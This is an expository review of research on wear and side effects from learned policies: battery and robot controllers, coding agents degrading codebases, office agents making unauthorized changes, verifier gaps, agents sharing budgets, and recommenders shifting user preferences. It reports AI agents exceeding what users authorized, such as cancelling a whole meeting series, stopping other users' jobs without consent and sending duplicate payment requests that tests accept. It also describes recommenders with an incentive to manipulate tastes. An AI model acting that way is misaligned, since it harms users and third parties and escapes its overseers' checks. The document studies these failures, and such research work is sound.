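A battery loses capacity as it charges and discharges, and one deep cycle does more damage than several shallow ones that move the same energy. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage grows with the square of a cycle's depth. One cycle of 80 percent of capacity then does 80² = 6,400 units of damage, while four cycles of 20 percent do 4 × 20² = 1,600.

The wear an action causes depends on the cycle it becomes part of, which the controller doesn't know in advance. Consider a battery whose charge falls from 90 percent to 40, rises to 50 and then falls to 20. Engineers usually divide such a record into cycles with a method called rainflow counting. It treats the movement between 40 and 50 as a small cycle with a depth of 10 percentage points, and joins the rest into a single fall from 90 to 20, with a depth of 70. When the charge was at 50, the controller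 couldn't know whether it would later drop below 40. A discharge that stopped at 45 would have stayed within the small cycle, but this one continued below 40 and deepened the large one.

A reward that charges for a cycle only when the cycle closes would be accurate, but it would be zero at most steps and would arrive long after the actions responsible. Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a running estimate. Their controller divides requests from a power grid between two batteries, which must absorb or supply energy from moment to moment to keep the grid in balance. For each battery the program remembers the last turning point, the charge at which the current rise or fall began. When a small cycle closes, the program discards it and goes back to the earlier turning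 point, so in the example above the reference returns from 50 to 90. Each action then costs

h(distance from the turning point after the action) − h(distance before it)

where h is a damage function that rises steeply with depth. With the squared function used above, moving from 0 to 10 points away costs 100, and moving from 30 to 40 points away costs 700. The controller thus has a reason at every step to turn back early or to use the other battery.

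Srinivasa and colleagues trained the controller on this stand-in reward but evaluated it with a full rainflow count. On a signal recorded from an American grid operator in 2013, with two batteries of 100 units each, the counted damage was 0.0151 when the batteries shared requests in proportion to their size. It was 0.0087 under a rule that maximised the stand-in reward for the next step alone, and 0.0068 under the learned policy. Much of the improvement came from penalising damage, and a smaller part from planning ahead. In four of the eleven combinations of battery sizes, the learned policy did exactly as much damage as the one-step rule.

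A lower stand-in cost can come with more damage. In a synthetic test with batteries of 3 and 5 units, the learned policy had the lowest stand-in cost, at 24.6 against 28.4 for the one-step rule and 41.6 for proportional sharing, but the highest counted damage, at 0.35 against 0.28 and 0.31. The extra damage would not have been visible from the rising reward alone. The one-step rule had a lower stand-in cost than proportional sharing at all nine sizes in that test, but did more damage at seven of them. The paper calls the reduction in damage consistent, but its own figures do not support this for small batteries.

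Fast charging causes a different kind of loss, which depends on the current. Padisala, Haskara and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Approach*, included ageing in both the state and the reward. In their simulation, each episode covers 100 full charges instead of one, so the consequences of early charges appear before the episode ends. After each charge, the policy adjusts the current for the next. It also estimates how much active material, the part of the electrode that stores charge, remains in the cell. The reward favours a high current, a high remaining capacity and an accurate estimate, with a large penalty if the active material falls below 70 percent of its original amount.

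Under one learned policy, a simulated battery lost 8.54 percent of its capacity after 100 charges. With a fixed charging current, it lost 9.61 percent. A second learned policy, which had no information about ageing and no reward for preserving capacity, kept raising the current, and the battery lost 10.34 percent, more than with the fixed current.

The gain over fixed charging is harder to interpret, because the ageing-aware policy protected the battery partly by charging more slowly as it aged. The fixed current was 1.5C, where 1C is the current that would fill the battery in one hour. At the lowest level of ageing in the model, the percentage of capacity lost in each charge is about

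0.0106 × C^4.577 + 0.0338

which gives 0.044 at 1C and 0.101 at 1.5C. A fixed charge at 1C would thus have cut the loss per charge by more than half, at the price of longer charging. A fairer test of the learned policy would compare it with a fixed current that takes the same total time.

### How far a price on wear can go

All these remedies depend on someone knowing what wears out and being able to quantify it. Ségas and colleagues fitted their heat model to two recordings of more than four hours each and checked it on 21 others, including some from a second robot. When they fitted the same model without electrical power measurements, using only temperatures, it estimated the robot's idle consumption at 18 watts instead of the measured 44 and predicted new runs less accurately. Few operators of a learned policy have a comparable model of their machine, and there is no equivalent of a heat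 equation for a codebase or a population of users.

A simple penalty can still help a lot if it targets the right quantity. In simulation, with the 5-kilogram load, the ordinary walking controller would have heated its hottest motor towards 131 °C. A penalty on squared torque reduced this to 80 °C, and the full heat model reduced it to 72 °C. The torque penalty needed no heat model, but its designers had to know that torque was causing the heating.

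A controller can still wear out parts if its reward does not penalise that wear. The battery controller of Srinivasa and colleagues, for example, accounts for cycles but not for temperature or ageing with time. It could avoid deep cycles yet keep a battery in conditions that age it faster, without lowering its reward. General penalties on side effects are meant to cover such omissions without a list of what can break. Direct measurements of a machine's condition can reveal the omissions afterwards.

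The size of the penalty for wear also matters. Running earns the toy robot 2 more than walking while the robot is new, so a learner that looks only at each day's return will always walk if the penalty per run is above 2. With a penalty of 1.5, it runs for 29 days, until wear has reduced the advantage of running below the penalty, and then walks. By that time the motors have lost a quarter of their capacity, and the robot earns about 677 in 100 days, before subtracting the penalty, instead of the 800 it would earn by always walking. The correct penalty on any day is 1 percent of everything the robot could still earn afterward, which falls from about 8.1 on the first day to zero on the last. A constant penalty of 3 makes the robot walk throughout, which earns only 22 less than the best schedule.

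Setting a penalty too high can hurt performance. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* reports that heavy temperature penalties tend to make walking robots overcautious even when their motors are cool. It addresses this with a residual policy, a second policy that corrects the first. Seyde and colleagues found a more extreme case in tasks where reward is rare and force is penalized. Controllers that could choose any amount of force learned to use little, explored too little to find the reward and ended with a return of zero.

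## How language-model agents degrade codebases, records and shared resources

Code degrades when it becomes hard to change. No sensor can measure this, but programmers recognise it, and they call the resulting extra work technical debt. Language-model agents now write much of the code that later agents have to extend. They also work in people's email accounts, calendars and payment apps, where a single wrong action can do lasting damage, and they share budgets with other people's agents.

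### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes when agents keep building on their own work. The May 2026 version has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, each of which adds requirements. An agent writes the first version from an empty folder. At every later checkpoint it receives the new requirements and its existing code, but no record of the earlier conversation. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that scatters rules about Python throughout its first version will have to rewrite them later. The requirements describe only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests.

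The main measure of decline is structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function f has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines of code. CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function and is roughly one more than the number of points where it branches. Then

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

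Suppose a small search tool has three functions and an agent has to add six branches. It can squeeze them into the function that finds matches, or write a new function:

| Function | Before | Branches added to existing function | Branches in a new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load files | 4 × √25 = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Find matches | 8 × √36 = 48 | 14 × √49 = 98 | 48 |
| Print results | 3 × √16 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
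| New function | none | none | 7 × √16 = 28 |
| Erosion | 0/80 = 0 | 98/130 = 0.75 | 0/108 = 0 |

Because of the cut-off, a small change in complexity can change the score sharply in a small program. The matching function would not have counted at a complexity of 10, but at 11 it would have brought erosion to about 0.7.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, largely by giving each of seven command-line options its own pair of nearly identical branches. Verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5 percent of runs.

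For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits, or saved changes, from each of 473 Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion in the repositories rose by a median of 0.0053 from one sampled commit to the next, compared with 0.0264 per checkpoint for the agents. Erosion increased in 53 percent of the human repositories, though this figure covers only 196 of them. Verbosity increased in 68 percent, not far below the agents' rate.

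Instructions to write clean code helped at the start. When the prompt warned against wasteful patterns and oversized functions, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and GPT 5.3 Codex's from 0.64 to 0.42. Quality still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average, and only GPT 5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The cleaner code was no more correct. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 14.8 percent of checkpoints with the plain prompt and 9.2 percent with the warnings.

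### How much of this is wear

The agents' code is clearly more tangled than code in the average maintained repository, but the evidence that it becomes more tangled as they extend it is weaker. Problems average about 5.4 checkpoints, so a rise of 0.0264 per step adds only about 0.12 over a whole problem. The gap between the agents and the human repositories is 0.34, so most of it must already exist at the first checkpoint, before the agent has any of its own code to build on.

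The two rates are also hard to compare because a checkpoint doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of human work. A commit may fix a single line, whereas agents changed the equivalent of almost 30 percent of the program even at late checkpoints, but hundreds of other commits may lie between two sampled ones. "Five times faster" therefore has no clear meaning. Later checkpoints also require the program to do more, and human programmers meeting the same growing requirements might have added branches too.

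Erosion is also a poor predictor of how the agent will do at the next checkpoint. Its correlation was −0.018 with the pass rate at that checkpoint and 0.167 with the cost. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. The cost per checkpoint more than doubled over the course of a problem, but longer programs and harder requirements could explain that without any decline in quality.

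Newer models have not clearly done better. The figures below are from the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, in early December 2026. The first two rows come from the May version. Effort is the amount of reasoning the model may do.

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Average erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.760 |
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.494 |
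| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.700 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.701 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 |

More effort lowered Opus 5.5's erosion by 0.2, more than the difference between some model generations. All the newer models remain well above the human average. The leaderboard reports average levels but not rates of change, so it is unclear whether the newer models' code declines more slowly.

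### The same task from two histories

A better test of damage gives an agent the same later task twice, once in the code it left behind and once in reference code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues ran this test in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026). They took 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python repositories. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the human developers' versions of the earlier changes and once on top of its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results.

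Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code instead of the developers' code. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The gap widened from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When success also required passing the tests for earlier changes, agents succeeded in 33.6 percent of cases from the developers' code and 19.6 percent from their own.

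Most of this harm came from bugs rather than untidy code. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code already failed a test of an earlier change, and only 1.9 percent of the runs that began this way ended with all tests passing. Old bugs also interfered with new work. In a library for reading file comparisons, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting the input into lines, then reused it for the next change and failed that one as well. The same agent completed the second change when it started from the developers' code. When an agent's code had passed all earlier tests, the agent did about as well starting from that code as from the developers' code. The difference was 2.7 points in favor of the agent's code, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.5 to 6.1.

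Part of the measured harm comes from unfinished work. In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, which left the repository worse than the developers would have left it but no worse than before. The sequences are also short. The developers' changes had a median length of 17 lines, and an agent inherits at most two of its own changes, so tangled code has little chance to build up. Pan and colleagues can therefore rule out a large harm from two working changes, but they can't rule out one from two hundred.

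An earlier experiment found that agent-written code can be harder for agents to build on even when it works. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of working functions and had agents rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests, then gave agents the same follow-up tasks on the rewritten code and on the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks on the rewritten code, by up to 13.1 points. Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the difference, while changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more.

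The two results conflict less than they seem to. Patel and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Their follow-up tasks were issues that people had written about the human version of the code, which may have made them easier to solve on that version. Pan and colleagues' estimate for the new task alone is uncertain enough that working agent code could still cause a loss of 3.8 points. In both experiments, the harm came mainly from what the code did, including behaviour that no test covered, and much less from how complicated it looked.

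Untidy code on its own seems to make agents less efficient. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi (2026) built pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in how clean their code was, and ran 660 trials with Claude Code. The pass rate was the same on both versions. On the cleaner ones, the agent used 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, and returned 34 percent less often to files it had already opened. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells code-analysis software, but the result is hardly favorable to its product.

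Any change in real repositories has been small so far. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion in a typical repository was 0.014 higher after January 2024 than before, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of coding tools from everything else that changed.

### Changes to records that nobody requested

An agent that handles records can do damage in one step. Suppose a user asks it to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and it cancels that meeting and then the whole series. A simple check that the requested meeting is gone would still pass.

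*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), published in October, measured how often such things happen in ordinary office work. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set A of changes that the user has authorized, plus a few bookkeeping changes that those entail. After a run, a program collects the set W of changes that the agent actually made, recording for each one the item affected and the fields altered. The unauthorized changes are those in W that are not in A:

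unauthorized changes = W \ A

The program also replays the agent's changes on the original data to check separately whether they achieved the user's goal. In the calendar example, the changes pass this check, but cancelling the series is in W and not in A.

Eleven models from early 2026 met the goal in 89.2 percent of 2,211 runs. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the goal. Ambiguous requests inflate the 12.8 percent figure. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan, but Alice has sent two. The agent's instructions require it to ask in such cases, so no change is authorized and any change counts as a violation. These tasks have no goal to check, so a run counts as meeting the goal even if the agent guesses wrong. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of the runs that met the goal included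 an unauthorized change.

A model's success rate is a poor guide to how often it makes unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6 percent, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent.

SABench scores whether an agent had permission to act, not whether it caused harm. An agent that correctly guesses which email the user meant gets the same mark as one that sends the wrong document to a client. An agent with permission to delete a file may destroy something the user needed without SABench recording a violation. About half of the runs with violations affected someone outside the workspace. These effects are harder to repair, because a user can delete an unwanted comment on a ticket but cannot take back an email that a client has read. Penalties based on reachability or attainable utility are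 meant to score such losses of options directly, without a list of permissions.

### What success checks miss

Most agent benchmarks have no list of permitted changes. Their tests inspect the result of a run, and *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, October 2026) showed that these tests can miss an extra change. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich edited correct solutions by hand and ran the benchmarks' own tests on the results.

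In one AppWorld task, the agent has to ask three coworkers for their shares of a dinner bill through Venmo. If it sends one request twice, a coworker gets two demands for the same money, but the run still passes because the tests match requests to people without counting them. Repeating the last action changed the data in five of 16 task templates, and the tests accepted the duplicate in two of those five. An added test that counted the new records caught every duplicate and still passed the correct solutions.

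WorkArena has a different gap. A script on the web page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page and the flag can disappear. A check made once, after submission, passed all 36 valid runs in which an extra field was filled in. Both benchmarks' tests caught the omissions and wrong values that Abrich planted. They verify that the requested change happened, but they don't reliably check that everything else stayed the same. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the tests' source code, so the audit shows which errors the tests can miss, but not how common those errors are.

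These gaps also matter for training, because developers use the same tests as rewards. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner bill, and all three would give the duplicate request full reward. Training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates, so how often a trained agent sends them would depend on its other habits, such as what it does after an error message.

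*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models in September on AppWorld tasks with added hazards. In some tasks, an action such as a payment returns an error that doesn't show whether it went through. The agent should check before it tries again, since it might otherwise pay twice. With this hazard alone, the weaker models failed 34 percent of the tasks they had passed without it. Stronger models lost more tasks to messages from other people who contradicted the user. With these two hazards and two others present at once, Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate fell from 96.6 to 56.0 percent. A failed task doesn't necessarily cause damage, but the grading program also records duplicate payments and irreversible effects outside the task, including in runs that pass.

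### Several agents, one budget

When several people's agents share a resource, each agent can act sensibly for its own user and still leave the group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user has a separate agent to teams in which one coordinating agent serves everyone. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue of code changes before a release.

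In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers want jobs run overnight, and their shared budget of tokens is too small for all of them. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best achievable value:

| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Larger teams scored lower, and their low scores were most closely associated with money spent on jobs that never finished. Many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group's total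 score can hide individual users' losses.

Much of this loss was avoidable. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when a lead agent was responsible for ranking jobs by value. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar succeeded in 70.5 percent of cases. Their success rate rose to 95.3 percent when their instructions ruled out alternatives to a same-day visit and told them to act on what other callers had said. The coordinator succeeded in 84.3 percent of cases without these instructions. In group orders, agents often checked out before reading what other users wanted. Blocking checkout until they had read their messages turned 73.1 percent of failed Opus 5 runs into successes, compared with 45.5 percent when the runs were repeated without this change.

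Groups of agents can also waste a resource by leaving it unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that learned of a success at one of two services sometimes all chose that service and left the other idle.

These experiments measure waste within a single run, not lasting depletion, because every run starts with a full budget or a fresh calendar. Paliskara and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, GovSim, that does test whether agents use a shared resource sustainably, but it scores payoffs in a game rather than results for users.

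Tests that reset a shared resource before each run can hide the damage agents do by depleting it. Suppose several agents manage fishing boats on a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next year, up to 100 tonnes. The agents can catch 50 tonnes a year indefinitely. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow to 80. A second catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the agents catch all 40 in the third year. They have then caught 160 tonnes, compared with 150 at the sustainable rate, but there are no fish left for later years. A test that refilled the lake every year would not show this collapse and would rank the overfishing agents first.

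## When users adapt to the policy and the policy is retrained on the result

People adapt to the policies they deal with. Users of a video app develop tastes for what it shows them, and pedestrians learn how automated cars behave at a crossing. The operator then retrains the policy on data from people who have already adapted. Trivedi and colleagues expect AI to let organisations change a policy within days, while skills, routines and norms take weeks to years to follow.

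### An incentive to change the user

Suppose a user watches 5 minutes of gardening videos a day. She would watch only 3 minutes of celebrity gossip at first, but each day of it adds a minute, up to a maximum of 10. Over ten days, she would watch 50 minutes of gardening or 72 minutes of gossip. A policy trained to maximize each day's viewing shows gardening, because gossip does worse on the first day, while one trained to maximize the ten-day total shows gossip. The longer horizon gives the recommender an incentive to change the user, whereas it helps with the toy robot because it brings the wear into the objective.

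Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, gave an early account of this incentive and a way to estimate its effects before deployment. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and the chosen item as a vector xₜ, and model the value of the engagement as uₜ · xₜ. The operator never sees the preferences, only the lists it offered and the items the user picked. From this history, a neural network predicts a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The researchers train the network so that this distribution, combined with an assumed rule for how people choose from a list, predicts the user's actual choices. To test a new policy, they use it to pick the next list, sample a choice for the simulated user, add both to the history and repeat.

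Carroll and colleagues judge the predicted change by its distance from "safe shifts", changes that they are willing to trust. One safe shift is no change at all, so that the user keeps her initial preferences. Another is what they call the natural shift, the way her preferences would develop if a recommender showed her items at random. The measure values the items she chose under the policy twice, by her preferences at the time and by the safe ones:

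D = Σ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ]

In the gardening example, ten days of gossip are worth 72 by the user's changing taste but only 30 by her initial taste, so D is 42. For gardening, D is zero. The penalised training objective adds engagement as valued by her actual, initial and natural preferences. If a random feed would have left her taste unchanged, gossip scores 72 + 30 + 30 = 132 and gardening scores 50 + 50 + 50 = 150, so a long-horizon policy now shows gardening.

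Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, by each of the three standards:

| Policy | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

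The long-horizon policy produced the most engagement, with items that the same users would have found worthless at the start. The short-horizon policy also shifted preferences, but less. The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts. It also reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss.

These figures come from training on the simulated users themselves. When the researchers trained the penalised policy on a learned model of those users instead, the policy did almost as well. But the learned model overestimated the value of the unpenalised long-horizon policy, as measured by natural preferences, at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the policies correctly, so such a model may be more useful for choosing between policies than for certifying that one of them is safe.

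The simulation favours the effect it demonstrates. Its users drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold, and users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up to give a long-horizon policy something to exploit, and they say that not all real settings will have this property.

### Evidence from real users

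One large experiment shows how a brief intervention can have lasting effects through a recommender that keeps learning. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users until one appeared in the user's feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, the treated group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app at night during the campaign than the control group. Eight weeks after the platform stopped the boost, the difference was still 3.6 percent.

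Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to the recommender. They think it had shown some users too little celebrity content for it to detect that they liked it, and that their response to the reminders supplied the missing data. In the following weeks, treated users' feeds contained more games, anime and sports and fewer books and news videos. Shares changed by 1 to 4 percent. The categories that gained were mostly ones that celebrity fans already watched.

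On this account, the users already had these tastes, and the policy changed. The experiment can't fully establish that, because it randomised the reminders and not the recommender's learning. Treated users also played a larger share of the videos offered to them in almost every category. Either better matching or a change in their habits would explain this.

Evidence on political opinions is mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of users' opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no significant effect on these opinions. Neither switch significantly affected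 party identification, hostility between parties or wellbeing.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after it was switched off. If this is right, the effect resembles wear, since removing the cause does not repair it. An earlier experiment that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram and found no political effect could then have missed a change that had already happened. But the two groups on X may have differed in other ways. Only 24 percent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and such people may respond differently to an algorithm.

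*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is evidence against a strong immediate effect but provides little evidence about years of use. The seven weeks on X may also have been too short for some outcomes. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that political identities may shift much more slowly than opinions on current issues.

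*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a paper on feedback loops in recommender systems, notes that experiments on real users tend to be short, while simulations can cover long periods but depend on their assumptions. None of the three experiments with real users compared a policy trained for long-run engagement with a short-horizon one. These experiments show that feeds can change behaviour and some opinions, but don't test whether a recommender gains by making its users easier to satisfy.

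### Whether a changed preference is damage

The definition of damage used for the robot compares how well a fixed test policy performs in two environments. It gives a perverse result in the gardening example if the reward is minutes watched. After ten days of gossip, a policy that shows gossip gets 10 minutes a day from the user, but it would get only 3 if she had been watching gardening. The damage is therefore −7, which counts as an improvement. Any measure based on the recommender's own reward will count successful manipulation as a benefit, so the assessment needs to use the user's own standard.

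One option is to judge the policy by the user's initial preferences. This protects her against manipulation, but it also treats learning to enjoy opera as a loss. Carroll and colleagues call this standard very crude and do not want a system that tries to keep people's tastes static. Judging the policy by her later preferences avoids that problem, but the policy can shape those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues intend the natural shift as a compromise. Ideally, they would ask how a user's preferences would develop if she had access to all content, could take it all in and had full control over how her tastes changed. Nobody can observe such a person, so they substitute a random feed. This removes the recommender's influence but has effects of its own, and it may be a poor standard for someone who would have found a lasting interest through good suggestions. They also concede that their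 method treats preferences as something people simply have, whereas some psychologists argue that people partly create their preferences by acting.

The sleep campaign shows how far the standards can diverge. It failed in its stated aim of reducing late-night use, but if Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, users received more of what they already wanted. The shift on X is even harder to classify, because whether a more conservative opinion is better or worse is itself a political question. The choice of standard matters less when the standards agree, as when a user says both before and after the change that she would rather have been asleep.

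### Stable and optimal policies

A recommender's developers usually retrain it on recent data. To analyse what such retraining leads to, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let the rewards and the transition probabilities, which determine the next state, depend on the deployed policy. Write M(π) for the environment that results from deploying π, and J(π′, M(π)) for the performance of a policy π′ in that environment. A policy π is stable if

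J(π, M(π)) ≥ J(π′, M(π)) for every π′

and optimal if

J(π, M(π)) ≥ J(π′, M(π′)) for every π′.

We evaluate each alternative to π in the environment that π has produced when testing for stability, and in the environment that the alternative would itself produce when testing for optimality.

An example from Mandal and colleagues has one state and two actions, which could be showing a documentary and showing a comedy. The more documentaries users see, the less they enjoy the next one and the more they enjoy a comedy. If θ is the share of documentaries, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a documentary and 0.5 + 0.2θ for a comedy. When a quarter of the videos are documentaries, these rewards are 0.45 and 0.55, for an average of 0.525. Retraining on these data produces a policy that shows only comedies. Both rewards are then 0.5, so further retraining leaves the policy unchanged, even though its average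 reward is lower than that of the mixture it replaced.

The same thing happens with the toy robot, whose wear is lasting. Let M(π) be its condition after 100 days under π. If the robot has always run, its motors have 36.6 percent of their capacity left, and on the next day it can earn 3.66 by running or 2.93 by walking. Running still earns more, so "always run" is stable. If the robot has always walked, it can earn 10 by running or 8 by walking, so "always walk" is not stable. Yet a robot that always walks is by then earning more than twice as much per day as one that always runs, and has been ahead in total since day 48. Retraining on the next day's returns selects running from any starting policy and then never changes the policy again.

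The idea of stability comes from work on predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions on the loss, the error that training minimises. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, and that the only stable model can be the worst one. In a version of their example, a model has one parameter θ and loss −θz + θ²/2, and the data respond so that z = 0.75θ.

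If θ is 4, then z is 3 and the loss is −4. On these data, θ = 3 gives a lower loss of −4.5, but once the developer deploys it, z falls to 2.25 and the loss rises to −2.25. The next round of retraining gives θ = 2.25 and a loss of about −1.27 after deployment. Each round lowers the loss on the existing data but raises the loss after deployment, until θ reaches 0, where the loss is at its maximum of 0.

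A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, because data collected at such a point never contradict the model. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) concludes that retraining is not in general a reliable way to find an optimal model.

### What the convergence theorems promise

Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining approaches a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and training includes a strong enough penalty. Smoothness means that

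‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖

where d records how often a policy takes each action in each state, r stands for the rewards and P for the transition probabilities. A small change in behaviour can then cause only a small change in the environment. The penalty is (λ/2)‖d‖², which favours spreading behaviour evenly over states and actions, and the theorem requires

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

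where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor, by which the weight of a reward shrinks with each step of delay.

This condition requires a very large penalty weight λ. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.001, λ must exceed 197,000. If no single reward is above 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the reward would have almost no influence on the policy. Much weaker penalties can work in practice. In a simulated grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves, retraining with λ = 1 settled unless those agents reacted too sharply to changes in the learner's policy.

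Another of their theorems bounds the gap between the policy that retraining reaches and the optimal one. The bound shrinks to zero as the sensitivities do, so it is most reassuring when the policy hardly affects its environment and could do little damage anyway.

In this framework, the environment responds fully and immediately to each new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead models an environment that depends in each round on both the current policy and the environment in the previous round. Users of a platform, for example, may need several rounds to get used to a change, so retraining after every round would use data from people who have only partly adapted.

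The developer can instead wait several rounds between updates and use only the last round's data. Rank and colleagues also propose combining data from all the rounds but taking more from recent ones, for example 100 records from the first round, 200 from the second and 400 from the third. They prove that all three methods approach a stable policy if the penalty is strong enough. In their simulations, the combined method settled fastest.

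Their proofs assume that the effects of earlier policies fade. If two different environments face the same policy from now on, the difference between them must shrink by at least a fixed proportion every round. Each policy, if kept in place, therefore leads to the same final environment whatever the starting one. This may be reasonable for habits that people can change back, but it rules out permanent damage. A toy robot with worn motors, for example, will never match a new one, even if both only walk from now on. The theorem does not cover the toy robot, although retraining on it still converges.

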